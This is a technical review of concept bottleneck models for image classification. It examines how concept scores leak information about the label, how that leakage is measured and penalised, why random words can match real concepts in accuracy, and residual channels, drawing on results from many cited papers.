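In the digit experiment, the encoder leaked by accident, but joint training rewards leakage. When a concept is absent, the usual concept loss for a predicted probability p is −ln(1 − p), which is 0.010 for p = 0.01 and 0.030 for p = 0.03. Giving the nines 0.03 instead of 0.01 adds about 0.010 to the average concept loss, while the average label loss can fall from ln 2 = 0.693 almost to 0. Leakage therefore lowers the total loss unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, exceeds about 68. Koh and colleagues used 1 or less. A very large λ would favour values that are closer together, such as 0.010 and 0.011, which the label predictor could still separate, though less easily.

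Mahinpei and colleagues tested joint training on artificial data with three independent concepts, each equally likely to be true or false. The label was positive if at least two concepts were true, but the model had units for only two of them. When one of those two is true and the other is false, the label depends on the third. The researchers scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. The two concepts differ in half of the positive examples and half of the negative ones, so a model given only their true values can do no better than chance on a quarter of the pairs. Its best possible score is 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875, which a network trained on the true values achieved. The jointly trained model scored 0.999.

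The information about the third concept had moved into the other two units. Each unit predicted the missing concept with a score of about 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5. Even a model with units for all three concepts had some leakage, since each unit predicted the other two with scores above 0.6.

Leakage makes the models hard to interpret. As Mahinpei and colleagues point out, a predicted probability of "increased tremors" may be an excellent predictor of Parkinson's disease even if tremors themselves are not. Making the concept scores uncorrelated with one another did not prevent leakage in their experiments, because uncorrelated scores can still be dependent. For example, a number distributed symmetrically around zero is uncorrelated with its own square. They do see leakage as a useful warning sign, since the concept set probably needs revising if soft scores predict the label much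 better than hard ones.

### One concept that grades a knee

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found a more extreme case in the knee X-rays. They trained a separate model on each of the ten concepts alone. For comparison, they also predicted the grade from the true value of the same concept. The table summarises the errors on the same scale as before.

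| Source of the concept value | Average error with one concept | Lowest and highest | Error with all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.47 | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.64 | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.68 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True value | 0.69 | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The best jointly trained model had an error of 0.44, the same as the standard network of Koh and colleagues, which has no concept layer. That model had a single concept, and predictions from the concept's true value alone would have an error of 0.80 at best. Removing nine of the ten concepts raised the joint model's error by at most 0.08, so its accuracy depended very little on which concepts it had. These models used the same λ of 1 as the original study.

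Predicting from the true values of all ten concepts gave an error of 0.16, which confirms that the full set was close to sufficient. A developer who looked only at the joint models' accuracy would see almost no difference between using all ten concepts and using a single one.

Margeloiu and colleagues describe the sequential models as performing about as well as the true values, but sequential training had a lower error for nine of the ten concepts and tied on the other. Leakage like that found in the digit experiment could explain the difference, as could annotation mistakes that the encoder did not repeat.

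They also used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a chosen output, to examine which parts of a bird photograph the encoder uses. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird in both the joint and the independent model. For "leg colour", three saliency methods failed to highlight the leg. The researchers caution that existing saliency methods may not suit concept models well, but their result agrees with the later finding that encoders trained on voted attributes often infer the colour of a bird's body from its head.

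Using the wrong part of the image is a separate fault from leakage. An encoder that infers wing colour from the head may still pass on only the correct colour, while one that uses only the wing may leak the wing's length or texture through small differences in the colour score.

The label predictors also used the concepts differently from a predictor trained on the true attributes. Margeloiu and colleagues measured how much each attribute contributed to the choice of species and compared these contributions using R², which is 1 for a perfect match. R² was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one.

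### The price of passing on only yes or no

An obvious remedy is to round each score to yes or no before the label predictor receives it. Margeloiu and colleagues recommend combining these hard concepts with independent training, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), which notes that this reduces accuracy because the two parts of the model cannot adapt to each other.

Havasi and colleagues attribute the advantage of soft concepts to an insufficient concept set and an encoder that is too limited. Their autoregressive encoder addresses the encoder's limits by predicting hard concepts in sequence. This is slow to compute, and correcting one concept requires repeated random sampling to update the others.

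How much accuracy a model loses depends on what its concepts leave out. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega withheld relevant concepts. Their bird models used concepts from 12 of 27 attribute groups, and their animal models used 20 of 85 attributes. For the everyday images of CIFAR-10, they used 64 of 143 attributes proposed by a language model. In two other datasets, MPI3D and Shapes3D, the task was to name an object's shape, but the concepts described only other properties of the scene.

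| Dataset | Black box | Soft concepts | Hard concepts in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 100.0% | 99.9% | 24.2% |
| Shapes3D | 100.0% | 100.0% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 73.8% | 68.9% |
| Birds | 77.4% | 77.6% | 75.5% |
| Animals | 91.6% | 91.1% | 89.9% |

The soft models matched or nearly matched the black box's accuracy on every dataset. On MPI3D and Shapes3D, the concepts contain little information about an object's shape, so nearly all of that accuracy came from leakage. Hard concepts removed the leakage and lowered accuracy by 70 points or more. On the other three datasets, they lowered accuracy by one to five points.

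Galliamov and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy on birds. Their autoregressive model was 76.1% accurate, compared with 70.8% for a jointly trained soft model. They kept the full set of bird attributes, which is sufficient, so there was less accuracy to lose by using hard concepts. Their soft model was also about nine points less accurate than that of Koh and colleagues, so it was easier to beat.

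### How much can leak, and how to measure it

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,Ĉ),

the information that the soft scores Ĉ add about the label once the hard concept values C are known. If C stands for the true values, this quantity has a simple limit. The encoder computes Ĉ from the input alone, so by the data processing inequality

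I(Y;Ĉ|C) ≤ I(Y;X|C).

The scores cannot leak more information about the label than the concepts leave out. If the concept set is sufficient, this bound is zero, so the scores leak nothing about the label. They may still carry information about other concepts or the background, but they cannot support better predictions than the true concepts do. In the example with nines and sixes, the concept leaves out 1 bit and the score leaks all of it.

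I(Y;Ĉ|C) is hard to estimate because it involves all the concepts at once. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, used two measures from 2025 that consider only one or two concepts at a time. Concept-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information that a predicted concept ĉᵢ carries about the label compared with the true value cᵢ. Inter-concept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other compared with their true values. Apart from any rescaling, this gives

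CTL = average over concepts of [I(ĉᵢ;Y) − I(cᵢ;Y)]

ICL = average over pairs of concepts of [I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)].

The chain rule shows what CTL can miss. For each concept,

I(ĉᵢ;Y) − I(cᵢ;Y) = I(ĉᵢ;Y|cᵢ) − I(cᵢ;Y|ĉᵢ).

The first term on the right is the leaked information, and the second is the information lost to the encoder's errors in predicting the concept. An encoder that leaks 0.1 bits and loses 0.1 bits would have a CTL of 0. CTL also misses leakage that only appears when the label predictor combines several scores. Two scores can each be uninformative alone but determine the label together, like the two switches of the hall light.

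*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares two linear classifiers that do combine concepts, starting with those whose true values correlate least with the label. One classifier uses the model's scores and the other uses the true values. If the first does much better, the scores must contain information that the concepts do not. The paper gives the example of a model that recognises the class "male" by storing the name of a basketball team in the value for "young".

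### A leakage score of zero

Skirzyński and colleagues built a benchmark of synthetic robot images, so they knew exactly which information the concepts lacked. The task is to tell two types of robot apart by their body parts, and pointy feet matter more than any other feature. The training images and the concepts cover only six of the ten foot shapes. The other four appear on 40% of the test robots. Every foot concept is false for these robots, so the profile does not show whether their feet are pointy.

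The tests covered a standard bottleneck and three alternatives. CEM represents each concept as a learned list of numbers instead of a single score. ProbCBM uses a probability distribution over such lists. ECBM trains concept detection and label prediction together. The leakage scores come from one training run, and the accuracies are averages over ten runs.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
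| Standard bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 77.6% |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | 85.8% |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | 86.1% |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | 74.0% |

The black box had an accuracy of 88%. Among the first three models, those with more leakage came closer to it.

ECBM's scores are near zero because its concept predictions don't need to carry extra information. It predicts the label directly from the image and uses the concept predictions only after a user corrects one. For a user who wants to know why the model chose its initial answer, this is worse than leakage, because the listed concepts played no part in the choice. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained ECBM without teaching it the concepts, its accuracy rose by about eight points.

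A positive score can also mislead, because it shows that information is present but not that the model uses it. A simple classifier given CEM's values for the foot concepts could tell pointy feet from flat ones with 99% accuracy, even for the four unfamiliar shapes. But CEM's own label predictor had learned only from the six familiar shapes and made little use of this information.

To test whether models use the extra information, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced selected concept scores with the yes or no that each model had already predicted. These replacements correct no errors, so any fall in accuracy must come from what they remove or disturb. The standard bottleneck's accuracy did not change. For bottlenecks whose concepts CLIP had annotated automatically, accuracy on the affected robots fell by 5 to 11 points. Supplying the true values instead lowered it by 5 to 15 points.

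The researchers conclude that these models rely on leakage. But part of the fall may have occurred because each replacement set the score to an unusually high or low value, and the label predictor may have seen few such combinations in training.

A similar pattern appeared in real photographs of 25 bird species. A bottleneck with automatically annotated concepts identified 84.8% of the birds before any corrections but only 44.5% after receiving the true value of every concept. For a bottleneck trained on the original human annotations of each photograph, the same corrections raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6%. These figures come from a single training run.

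### Penalising the excess

The ordinary training objective permits all of this, because it does not limit what a unit Zⱼ holds beyond its concept Cⱼ. In the worst case, as Almudévar and colleagues point out, Zⱼ could encode the entire input and still predict the concept perfectly. Their Minimal CBM therefore adds a penalty on

I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ),

the information that the unit carries about the input beyond the concept.

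For a yes-or-no concept, the method sets a fixed target of 3 for yes and −3 for no. It adds noise with a variance of 1 to the encoder's output and penalises the squared distance between that output and the target. If the penalty reached zero, every image without the concept would have the same average value, and the unit could carry no other information about the image.

The noise makes small differences between concept probabilities hard to detect. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03 become −4.60 and −3.48. A label predictor can always tell these values apart without noise, but with noise of variance 1, the best threshold is right only 71% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 50% as the values move closer together. A model therefore cannot avoid the penalty by leaking information through ever smaller differences, as it can with the ordinary concept loss.

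To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues estimated how much a model's units reduce the uncertainty about a withheld property, beyond what the true concepts reveal. Each table cell gives this reduction, then the accuracy, both as percentages.

| Dataset | No penalty | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 / 99.9 | 10.7 / 92.7 | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.0 / 24.9 |
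| Shapes3D | 18.1 / 100.0 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 0.0 / 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 17.6 / 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 / 77.6 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 2.8 / 77.4 | 2.4 / 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.4 / 91.1 | 1.0 / 90.6 | 0.9 / 90.1 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

A weak penalty leaves task accuracy mostly intact, and a strong one lowers it towards the limit of what the concepts can support. On MPI3D and Shapes3D, the strong penalty gives almost the same accuracy as hard concepts in sequence, so both are probably close to that limit. Worse concept detection does not explain the fall, since concept accuracy on birds dropped only from 96.3% to 95.8%.

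With the weak penalty, measured leakage on Shapes3D fell to 2.5%, but the model was still 100% accurate using concepts that support only about 30% accuracy. The low leakage figure is misleading because the measurement tested for the withheld floor and wall colours and missed information about the object's shape, which is the label. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty removed very little leakage, and the researchers acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for such varied images.

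They see the lower accuracy as a sign that the predictions depend less on unnamed information, not as a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga, by contrast, defends leakage, arguing that real concept sets are rarely complete.

Galliamov and colleagues penalise I(X;C), which also includes information about the concepts themselves. They measured leakage with a score that rises when units carry more information about one another's concepts than the true values would. For a jointly trained soft model on birds, the penalty reduced this score from 4.69 to 2.00. Removing the half of the concepts that best predicted the species raised the score to 16.29 without the penalty and 13.23 with it.

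This penalty may not work by limiting information. Galliamov and colleagues found that, in some measurements, ordinary bottlenecks carried less information about the input than the penalised models did. They suggest that ordinary models discard useful details along with irrelevant ones. They also tried six strengths of the penalty, but the results were inconclusive.

Their penalty raised accuracy on birds, whereas the strong penalty of Almudévar and colleagues lowered it. The inequality for leakage suggests a reason. The full set of bird attributes leaves out nothing about the species, so penalizing extra information need not lower accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues had withheld more than half of the attribute groups, and their models needed the leaked information to make up for the missing attributes.

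## Meaningless concepts that match the accuracy of real ones

Most classification tasks have no annotated concepts, so many researchers build concept bottlenecks from two pretrained models. A language model lists the concepts, and an image-text model such as CLIP scores each image against every one. These bottlenecks can be nearly as accurate as classifiers without a concept layer, but in several experiments random words have given almost the same accuracy as real concepts.

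Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a typical version in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*. They asked GPT-3 which visual features would help distinguish each class in a photo. CLIP represents each image or phrase as an embedding, a list of d numbers, where d is 512 in the version they used. The concept score is the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the phrase's embedding, which is their inner product after both are rescaled to length 1. A linear classifier then predicts the class from the scores. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) uses 50 phrases per class by default, or 10,000 in total for the 200 bird species.

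Yan and colleagues then replaced the phrases for the birds with strings of one to five random English words. With 512 strings, the classifier was as accurate as with 512 phrases from GPT-3. Halving the number to 256 made little difference, but accuracy fell sharply with 64.

### Undoing the concept scores

Linear algebra explains this result. Let z be the image's embedding, rescaled to length 1, and let the rows of a matrix W be the embeddings of the k phrases, also rescaled. The concept scores are then

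s = Wz.

These are k linear equations in the d unknown entries of z. If at least d of the phrases are linearly independent, meaning that none of those d embeddings is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have exactly one solution:

z = W⁺s, where W⁺ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ.

When k = d, W⁺ is the ordinary inverse of W. A linear classifier on the embedding computes w·z + b for each class. Substituting the solution for z gives

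w·z + b = v·s + b, where v = (W⁺)ᵀw.

A linear classifier on the scores, with weights v, therefore gives exactly the same answer for every image.

Take d = 2, and suppose the only concepts are "emperors", with embedding (1, 0), and "magistrate", with embedding (0.6, 0.8). The scores are s₁ = z₁ and s₂ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂, so z₁ = s₁ and z₂ = 1.25s₂ − 0.75s₁. If a classifier on the embedding answers "cat" when z₁ − z₂ is positive and "dog" otherwise, a classifier on the scores can use

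z₁ − z₂ = 1.75s₁ − 1.25s₂.

An image with embedding (0.8, 0.6) has scores of 0.8 and 0.96, and both formulas give 0.2, so the answer is "cat". An image with embedding (0.6, 0.8) has scores of 0.6 and 1, and both formulas give −0.2, so the answer is "dog". A user who read the weights would conclude that looking like "emperors" is evidence that an animal is a cat.

Random directions are almost always linearly independent, so any d random words should work. The concept layer then keeps all the information in the embedding, though the embedding may already have lost some of the information in the image. The proof doesn't depend on what the words mean, so a bottleneck matching its embedding's accuracy is no evidence that the human concepts are the right ones.

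Yan and colleagues also tried similar phrases, each a random colour followed by "wings". These did worse than random words when there were many phrases, but better when there were few. The embeddings of "red wings" and "yellow wings" point in nearly the same direction, which makes it hard to recover z from the scores. If the two embeddings in the example were (1, 0) and approximately (1, 0.01), then z₂ = 100(s₂ − s₁). The classifier would need very large weights, which would also magnify any error in the scores a hundredfold.

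In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call this the linearity problem. Their linear bottlenecks classified photographs of 100 kinds of object and animal with more than 85% accuracy, whether the concepts were terms from Roman law or random strings such as "hboxpfschan". They argue that a linear concept layer followed by a linear classifier is one linear map, so the choice of concepts makes no difference. This holds only if there are enough independent concepts. A model with "emperors" as its only concept is also one linear map, but it cannot use z₂.

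### Fewer concepts than dimensions

Random concepts can also work when there are fewer than d of them. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, considered how closely a linear classifier on k random directions can reproduce the output w·z + b of a classifier on the embedding. They proved that the expected squared error is at most

λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² when k < d, and 0 when k ≥ d,

where λ_max is the largest variance of the embeddings in any direction.

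If the embeddings varied equally in all directions, the error would equal this bound, and 256 random directions out of 512 would miss half the variance of each class's output. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that if all the embeddings lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m random concepts are enough to reconstruct them exactly. For example, if CLIP's 512-number embeddings all lay in a 60-dimensional subspace, 60 random concepts would be enough.

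Schmalwasser and colleagues tested random directions on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Accuracy rose with the number of directions and approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Real concepts from a language model, a knowledge graph and an annotated image collection gave only marginally higher accuracy than the same number of random directions.

### A detector that looks for "bird pizza"

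Meaningless concepts can also match the accuracy of real ones because the labels used to train them reveal the class. The VLG-CBM of Srivastava and colleagues labels its training images with Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes. To limit the work, Grounding DINO searches each image only for the concepts a language model listed for that image's class.

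De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, replaced every concept for the birds with "bird" followed by a random word, such as "bird pizza". The model still came close to the black box's 76.7% accuracy, using only one or two concepts per prediction.

If "bird pizza" is on the list for cardinals and no other species, the detector never looks for it in photographs of other birds, so only cardinals can receive the label "yes". An encoder that learns to predict this label learns to recognise cardinals, and the concept acts as a class label. When De Santis and colleagues made the detector search every image for every phrase, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts. Real concepts then did slightly better than random ones when each prediction used few concepts.

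### Limiting the number of concepts per class

Reconstructing an embedding takes many scores at once, so Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting how many the classifier can use. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for each class:

NEC = (1/C) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0},

where C is the number of classes and Wᵢⱼ here is the classifier's weight for class i on concept j. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, which is few enough for a person to inspect. The table shows accuracy at this limit for random directions, for Label-free CBM (an earlier method with concepts from a language model) and for VLG-CBM.

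| Dataset and image network | Random directions | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, network trained on birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

With CLIP, the limit makes random directions much less accurate than VLG-CBM. But with a network trained on birds, random directions reach 68.9% accuracy, 15 percentage points higher than the real concepts of Label-free CBM. Their accuracy is also far above the 37.5% that Saralajew and colleagues obtained from the attributes people had recorded for each photograph. A network trained on birds has already learned to separate the species, so a few random directions may be enough to distinguish most of them.

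The limit applies to each class separately, so each species can use a different five of the 512 random directions. The method of Yan and colleagues instead uses every concept for every class, so an NEC of 5 left it with only five concepts for all 200 species. Its accuracy was 3.6%.

Limiting a model to one concept per class may not prevent the problem. If a concept in the two-dimensional example had the direction (1, −1), its score would be proportional to z₁ − z₂, and the sign of that score would be enough to separate cats from dogs, whatever the concept's name. A random direction is unlikely to separate the classes this well, but training can produce one that does, as it did for "bird pizza".

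The limit does make explanations more complete. Users often see only the five concepts that contributed most to a prediction, so Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species. This changed 49% of predictions from Label-free CBM, 81% from *Language in a Bottle* and 98% from the method of Yan and colleagues. It changed only 0.12% from VLG-CBM, which they trained with the limit.

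De Santis and colleagues object that NEC restricts the whole vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts, even though whole and peeled pineapples may need different concepts. They instead count the concepts that contribute to each decision. They define a concept's contribution as the absolute value of its score times its weight, and count how many of the largest contributions make up 95% of the total. They acknowledge that models with random words still do much better than chance when this count is limited.

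### Adding a nonlinear step

Tapli and colleagues propose several remedies under the name CBM-Suite. One is to put a ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between two linear layers of the concept encoder, so that the path from the embedding to the label is no longer a single linear map. With this change, replacing the relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on the 100-class dataset from roughly 85% to 60%. Guessing would give 1%, so the model kept most of its accuracy with meaningless concepts.

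The nonlinear step also made the model less accurate with real concepts, at 82.3% compared with 88.0% for the linear version. Training the classifier to imitate one without a bottleneck raised accuracy to 85.6% for the nonlinear model and 90.4% for the linear one.

A ReLU does not prevent a model from reconstructing the embedding. For any number a,

a = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a),

so an encoder with enough hidden units can still compute any linear map. The training targets are also cosine similarities, which are linear in the image-text model's embedding. If the encoder learned its targets perfectly, a linear classifier could undo the scores as before. The 25-point fall must therefore depend on the encoder's errors. The scores for random strings may simply be harder to predict from the separate image network that Tapli and colleagues used.

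### An entropy score for a list of concepts

CBM-Suite also includes a way to judge a list of concepts before training. Tapli and colleagues standardise an image's concept scores and keep the 100 highest. They then use the softmax function to convert these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and calculate the entropy. An image that matches a few concepts much better than the rest has low entropy, which they take as a sign of a suitable list. If all 100 concepts matched equally well, the entropy would be ln 100 ≈ 4.605.

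They averaged the entropy over the images in three datasets, using several image-text models. The table compares CLIP with a newer model, SAIL. The relevant concepts were human-annotated attributes for the bird dataset and phrases from GPT-3 for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Image-text model | Relevant concepts | Roman law | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 objects and animals | SAIL | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.565 |
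| 100 objects and animals | CLIP | 4.479 | 4.480 | 4.555 |
| Birds | SAIL | 4.305 | 4.491 | 4.553 |
| Birds | CLIP | 4.456 | 4.422 | 4.542 |
| Scenes | SAIL | 3.077 | 4.505 | 4.566 |
| Scenes | CLIP | 4.482 | 4.472 | 4.557 |

With SAIL, the relevant concepts have clearly lower entropy. With CLIP, Roman law appears to suit photographs of birds better than bird attributes do, and it also scores better than the relevant concepts for scenes. The supplement to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* nevertheless describes the separation between relevant and irrelevant concepts as consistent across all datasets and models. A second version of the score averages the concept scores within each class before calculating the entropy, but with CLIP, Roman law still scores better than bird attributes on the bird photographs.

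Tapli and colleagues then made a list of 75% bird attributes and 25% random words, and repeatedly removed the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. They report that 17.9% of the removed concepts were random words, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random. Random removal should give about 25%, so these figures are more likely the percentage of the list's random words that each method removed. If so, removing concepts by entropy left more than four fifths of the random words in the list.

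### Accuracy gain over random concepts

A more direct test is to train the same model with random concepts and compare. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, define the gain as

Δ = (accuracy with real concepts − accuracy with random concepts) / accuracy with random concepts.

They also propose a hierarchical bottleneck to make random concepts less useful. They arrange the classes in a tree and use a separate set of concepts for each decision, instead of giving one classifier all the concepts. The first decision might separate animals from vehicles, and a later one cats from dogs.

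On CIFAR-10, 60 random concepts gave 89.20% accuracy in a standard bottleneck and 76.46% in the hierarchical one. A linear classifier on the full 512-number embedding reached 94.59%. The next table gives the results for all five datasets; the other four use two concepts per class. The real concepts in the standard bottleneck come from the *Language in a Bottle* method.

| Dataset | Standard: random | Standard: real | Gain | Hierarchical: random | Hierarchical: real | Gain |
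|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 1.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 3.6% | 62.0% | 72.3% | 16.6% |
| Human actions | 79.2% | 84.6% | 6.9% | 72.8% | 84.6% | 16.3% |
| Birds | 52.2% | 65.1% | 24.7% | 47.1% | 65.7% | 39.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 68.8% | 69.9% | 1.6% | 64.9% | 70.8% | 9.1% |

The hierarchy lowers accuracy with random concepts because each decision can use fewer of them. On CIFAR-10 it divides the 60 concepts among four decisions. When Wang and Paschke gave each decision as many random concepts as the whole standard bottleneck had, the two models were about equally accurate again.

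The gain is more useful for comparing concept lists within one design than for comparing designs. On the human actions, both models are 84.6% accurate with real concepts, but the hierarchical one has more than twice the gain because it does worse with random words. The gain also shrinks as the number of concepts grows. With 512 independent phrases, real and random concepts can support the same linear classifiers, so the gain should be close to zero even if every real concept is meaningful.

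A large gain shows that the real phrases provide better directions for the task than random ones do, but not that the scores match what is in the image. The standard bottleneck's highest-scoring concepts for a photograph of a cat included "vehicle body paint" and "side doors". The hierarchical model did not assign vehicle concepts to the cat, but it assigned "orange streaks" to a belted kingfisher that had none.

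### Checking the concepts themselves

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the concepts separately from the task. They used synthetic images of single objects, such as a red striped square, for which they knew the true shape, colour and texture. The task was to classify each image as one of 36 kinds of object. They trained a classifier on each model's concept scores in the usual way, then gave the same scores to a fixed classifier that applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes.

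| Labels used to train the concept layer | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Fixed correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels on very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was nearly perfect in every case because it could learn to use any information in the scores. The fixed rule works only if each score measures the concept it is named after. With labels from Grounding DINO, the rule did little better than the 2.8% expected from guessing. The detector often missed concepts that were present, but concept accuracy can still be 85% despite these misses because most concepts are absent from any one image.

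Random labelling mistakes did little harm because they tend to cancel out during training. Systematic mistakes, such as marking "boat" in every image of water, lead the encoder to learn the wrong concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore propose measuring how strongly the labelling errors correlate with the image embedding. Grounding DINO had a slightly better average correlation than CLIP (0.142 compared with 0.152), although its concepts did far worse under the fixed rule. Calculating the correlation also requires true concept labels, which most real datasets lack.

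People can check the concepts in such datasets by looking at the images. For *Language in a Bottle*, annotators judged whether each phrase described images of its class and whether it applied to the ten images that CLIP scored highest for that phrase.

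## Adding an unnamed channel for what the concepts miss

Information that the concepts leave out can leak through the concept scores, but a designer can also give it a separate channel. This residual channel is a set of unnamed values r, computed from the input, that the label predictor receives along with the predicted concepts ĉ, so the prediction becomes ŷ = f(ĉ, r). Models with a residual channel often match the accuracy of a black-box model even when they have few concepts, but researchers disagree about whether people can still understand and correct these models.

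### Two hundred species and 22 concepts

In 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga tested an unnamed channel on the bird photographs. The photographs' 112 voted attributes fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour and size, and the test used seven groups chosen at random, which contained 22 concepts. It compared a strict bottleneck, trained independently, with a hybrid that had 500 unnamed units beside the 22 concepts. Both had linear label predictors. The strict model identified 47.6% of the birds and the hybrid 73.3%. Their concept scores were almost equally good at telling an image with a concept from one without it, ranking the pair correctly 93.9% of the time for the strict model and 93.7% for the hybrid.

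Supplying what the 22 concepts lack probably accounts for only part of the channel's gain. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, chose 22 concepts by the same procedure and gave their true values to a linear classifier, which was 84.9% accurate, well above the hybrid. Since each species has one voted profile and a linear classifier can distinguish any number of yes-or-no profiles, this figure implies that the 200 species have about 170 different profiles. If the image determines the species, the concepts leave out between 0.3 bits (when species share profiles only in pairs) and 0.8 bits (when 31 species share one profile). The species has an entropy of log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits, so the true concept values carry about 90% or more of the information about it.

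The strict model's larger problem is misreading the concepts in the image. With only 22 concepts, a single mistake may turn one species' profile into another's. As a rough estimate, it finds the right profile for 0.476/0.849 = 56% of the birds. A channel that supplied only the missing fraction of a bit would therefore raise the strict model's accuracy to about 56%. The rest of the hybrid's gain probably comes from the channel repeating or correcting information that the named concepts should have conveyed.

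### When is leakage benign?

Espinosa Zarlenga's argument for such a channel starts from I(Y;X|C) > 0, which means that the input X carries information about the label Y that the concepts C lack. A label predictor that sees only pure concept values cannot use this information, and user studies suggest that people put accuracy before interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the information must reach the predictor some other way, and that researchers should try to control leakage instead of eliminating it. The argument is strongest where the missing information changes the best answer, since otherwise a model that uses only the concepts need not lose any accuracy.

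Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localization. For a hybrid with channel R, they are

I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

I(Y;Ĉᵢ|R,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ),

where C₋ᵢ stands for all the concepts except the i-th. The chain rule gives I(Y;X|C) = I(Y;R|C) + I(Y;X|C,R), so sufficiency here means that the true concepts and the channel together leave nothing out. Localization should keep each concept's information in its own unit. If the channel also encoded wing colour, the label predictor could read it there, and correcting the wing-colour unit might change nothing.

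The localization formula does not always capture this aim. Suppose the only named concept for the hall light is the position of the first switch. An ideal channel would hold the position of the second, so that the predictor needs both. But the first switch carries 0 bits about the light alone and 1 bit once the channel is known, so this channel fails the localization test. A channel that holds the answer, lit or dark, passes both tests because it supplies the missing bit and the switch adds 0 bits with or without the channel. The predictor can then copy the channel and ignore the switch.

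To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. This term, L_int, is the label loss after every predicted concept has received its true value, with the channel unchanged. The lowest value that any label predictor can achieve is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

H(Y|C) does not depend on the model, so training can lower this minimum only by raising I(Y;R|C), which is at most I(Y;X|C). L_int therefore favours sufficiency.

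There is no similar proof for localization, only a hypothesis that it follows from neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions. L_int puts the true values in the concept units, so the simplest solution is to read them there and use the channel for the rest. As evidence, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network with L_int but no loss for predicting concepts. The 22 units that received true values during training still came to reflect their concepts, ranking pairs of images correctly 80.8% of the time.

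### Corrections with and without the extra loss

When the 500-unit hybrid was trained without L_int, its accuracy hardly changed when a user corrected its concepts. When it was trained with L_int, accuracy rose as the user made more corrections, and after several the hybrid was more accurate than the strict model was with all 22 concepts correct. The loss matters less when the concepts are complete. With all 112 attributes, even the hybrid trained without L_int improved with corrections, though less than the strict model did.

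Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the label predictors' weights. For each species, the hybrid's five most heavily weighted units included an average of 4.31 of the strict model's top five concepts. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared an average of 4.45, while a hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the strict model. The hybrid's top five could have come from any of 522 units, so this is good evidence that L_int makes the predictor give named concepts large weights.

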